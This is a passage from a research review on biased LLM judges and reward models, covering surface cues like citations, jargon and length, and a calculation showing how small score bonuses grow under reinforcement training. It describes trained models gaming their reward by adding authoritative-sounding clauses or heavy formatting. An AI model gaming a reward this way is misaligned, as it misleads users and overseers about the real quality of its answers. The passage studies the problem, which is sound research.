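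Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for such sensitivities inside three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity as it scored an answer with and without a surface cue, such as a few extra phrases, a citation or a more scholarly tone. Each kind of cue shifted the activity in its own direction. Adding that direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored normal scores on altered ones. If the cues are this separate, training could remove one sensitivity without changing the others. The study didn't follow a judge through such training, so this is an inference.

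### Why small effects matter in training

A cue that shifts a judge's score but never changes its verdict doesn't affect rankings based on verdicts. It can still affect training, because developers often use the score itself as the reward. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often typed decision models react to a cue without changing their verdict. For citations, emotional tone, claims about what most people prefer and the order of the answers, the median model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on 19 to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Verdicts changed about as often.

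A simple calculation shows how training can magnify such a movement. Developers commonly reward a model for high scores and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour, with a constant *β* that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a share *p* of the original answers contains an authoritative-sounding clause, and the judge gives these answers a bonus *b* but otherwise scores them like the rest. The behaviour that earns the most under this arrangement includes the clause in a share

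*p* × e^(*b*/*β*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^(*b*/*β*))

of answers. Take a bonus of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a clause that begins in 10% of answers:

| *β* | Share of answers with the clause after training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.005 | 86% |

A bonus of 0.02 would rarely change which of two benchmark answers wins, but a model trained to the optimum under a weak penalty would include the clause in most of its answers. Real training stops short of that optimum but moves toward it, and a model can add more than one such clause to an answer.

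Using only verdicts as the training signal reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Irrelevant cues mostly change close decisions, and training usually compares several answers that one model wrote to the same question. These tend to be closer in quality than answers in a benchmark, so irrelevant cues can change more of the decisions.

A reward model can also learn from people's choices to favor jargon without learning when people reject it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train their four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms in good answers. When the jargon was gratuitous, people chose the answer containing it only 21% of the time, but the reward models chose it in 48% of pairs, close to the overall human rate.

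Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The preference for lengthened answers fell by 15 points, towards the human rate, but disagreement with people over individual pairs fell by only 3 points, which could be chance. So the models chose long answers less often without clearly getting better at recognising which long answers people liked. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement fell by 17 and 23 points, so the models did get better at matching people's choices there.

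It is less clear how much these preferences change what a trained model writes. Hu and colleagues found that a model's answers grew much longer when it learned from preference pairs, but removing the effect of length from Fein and colleagues' reward models hardly changed how often they picked a correct maths answer. Neither result involves a judge from 2026. Training against a 2026 judge could well make answers shorter, since a penalty for padding accumulates in the same way as a reward. If the judge also favoured elaboration or markdown, the model could learn to write compact, heavily formatted answers that sound more authoritative than they are, and anyone checking only average length would conclude that the problem had gone away.
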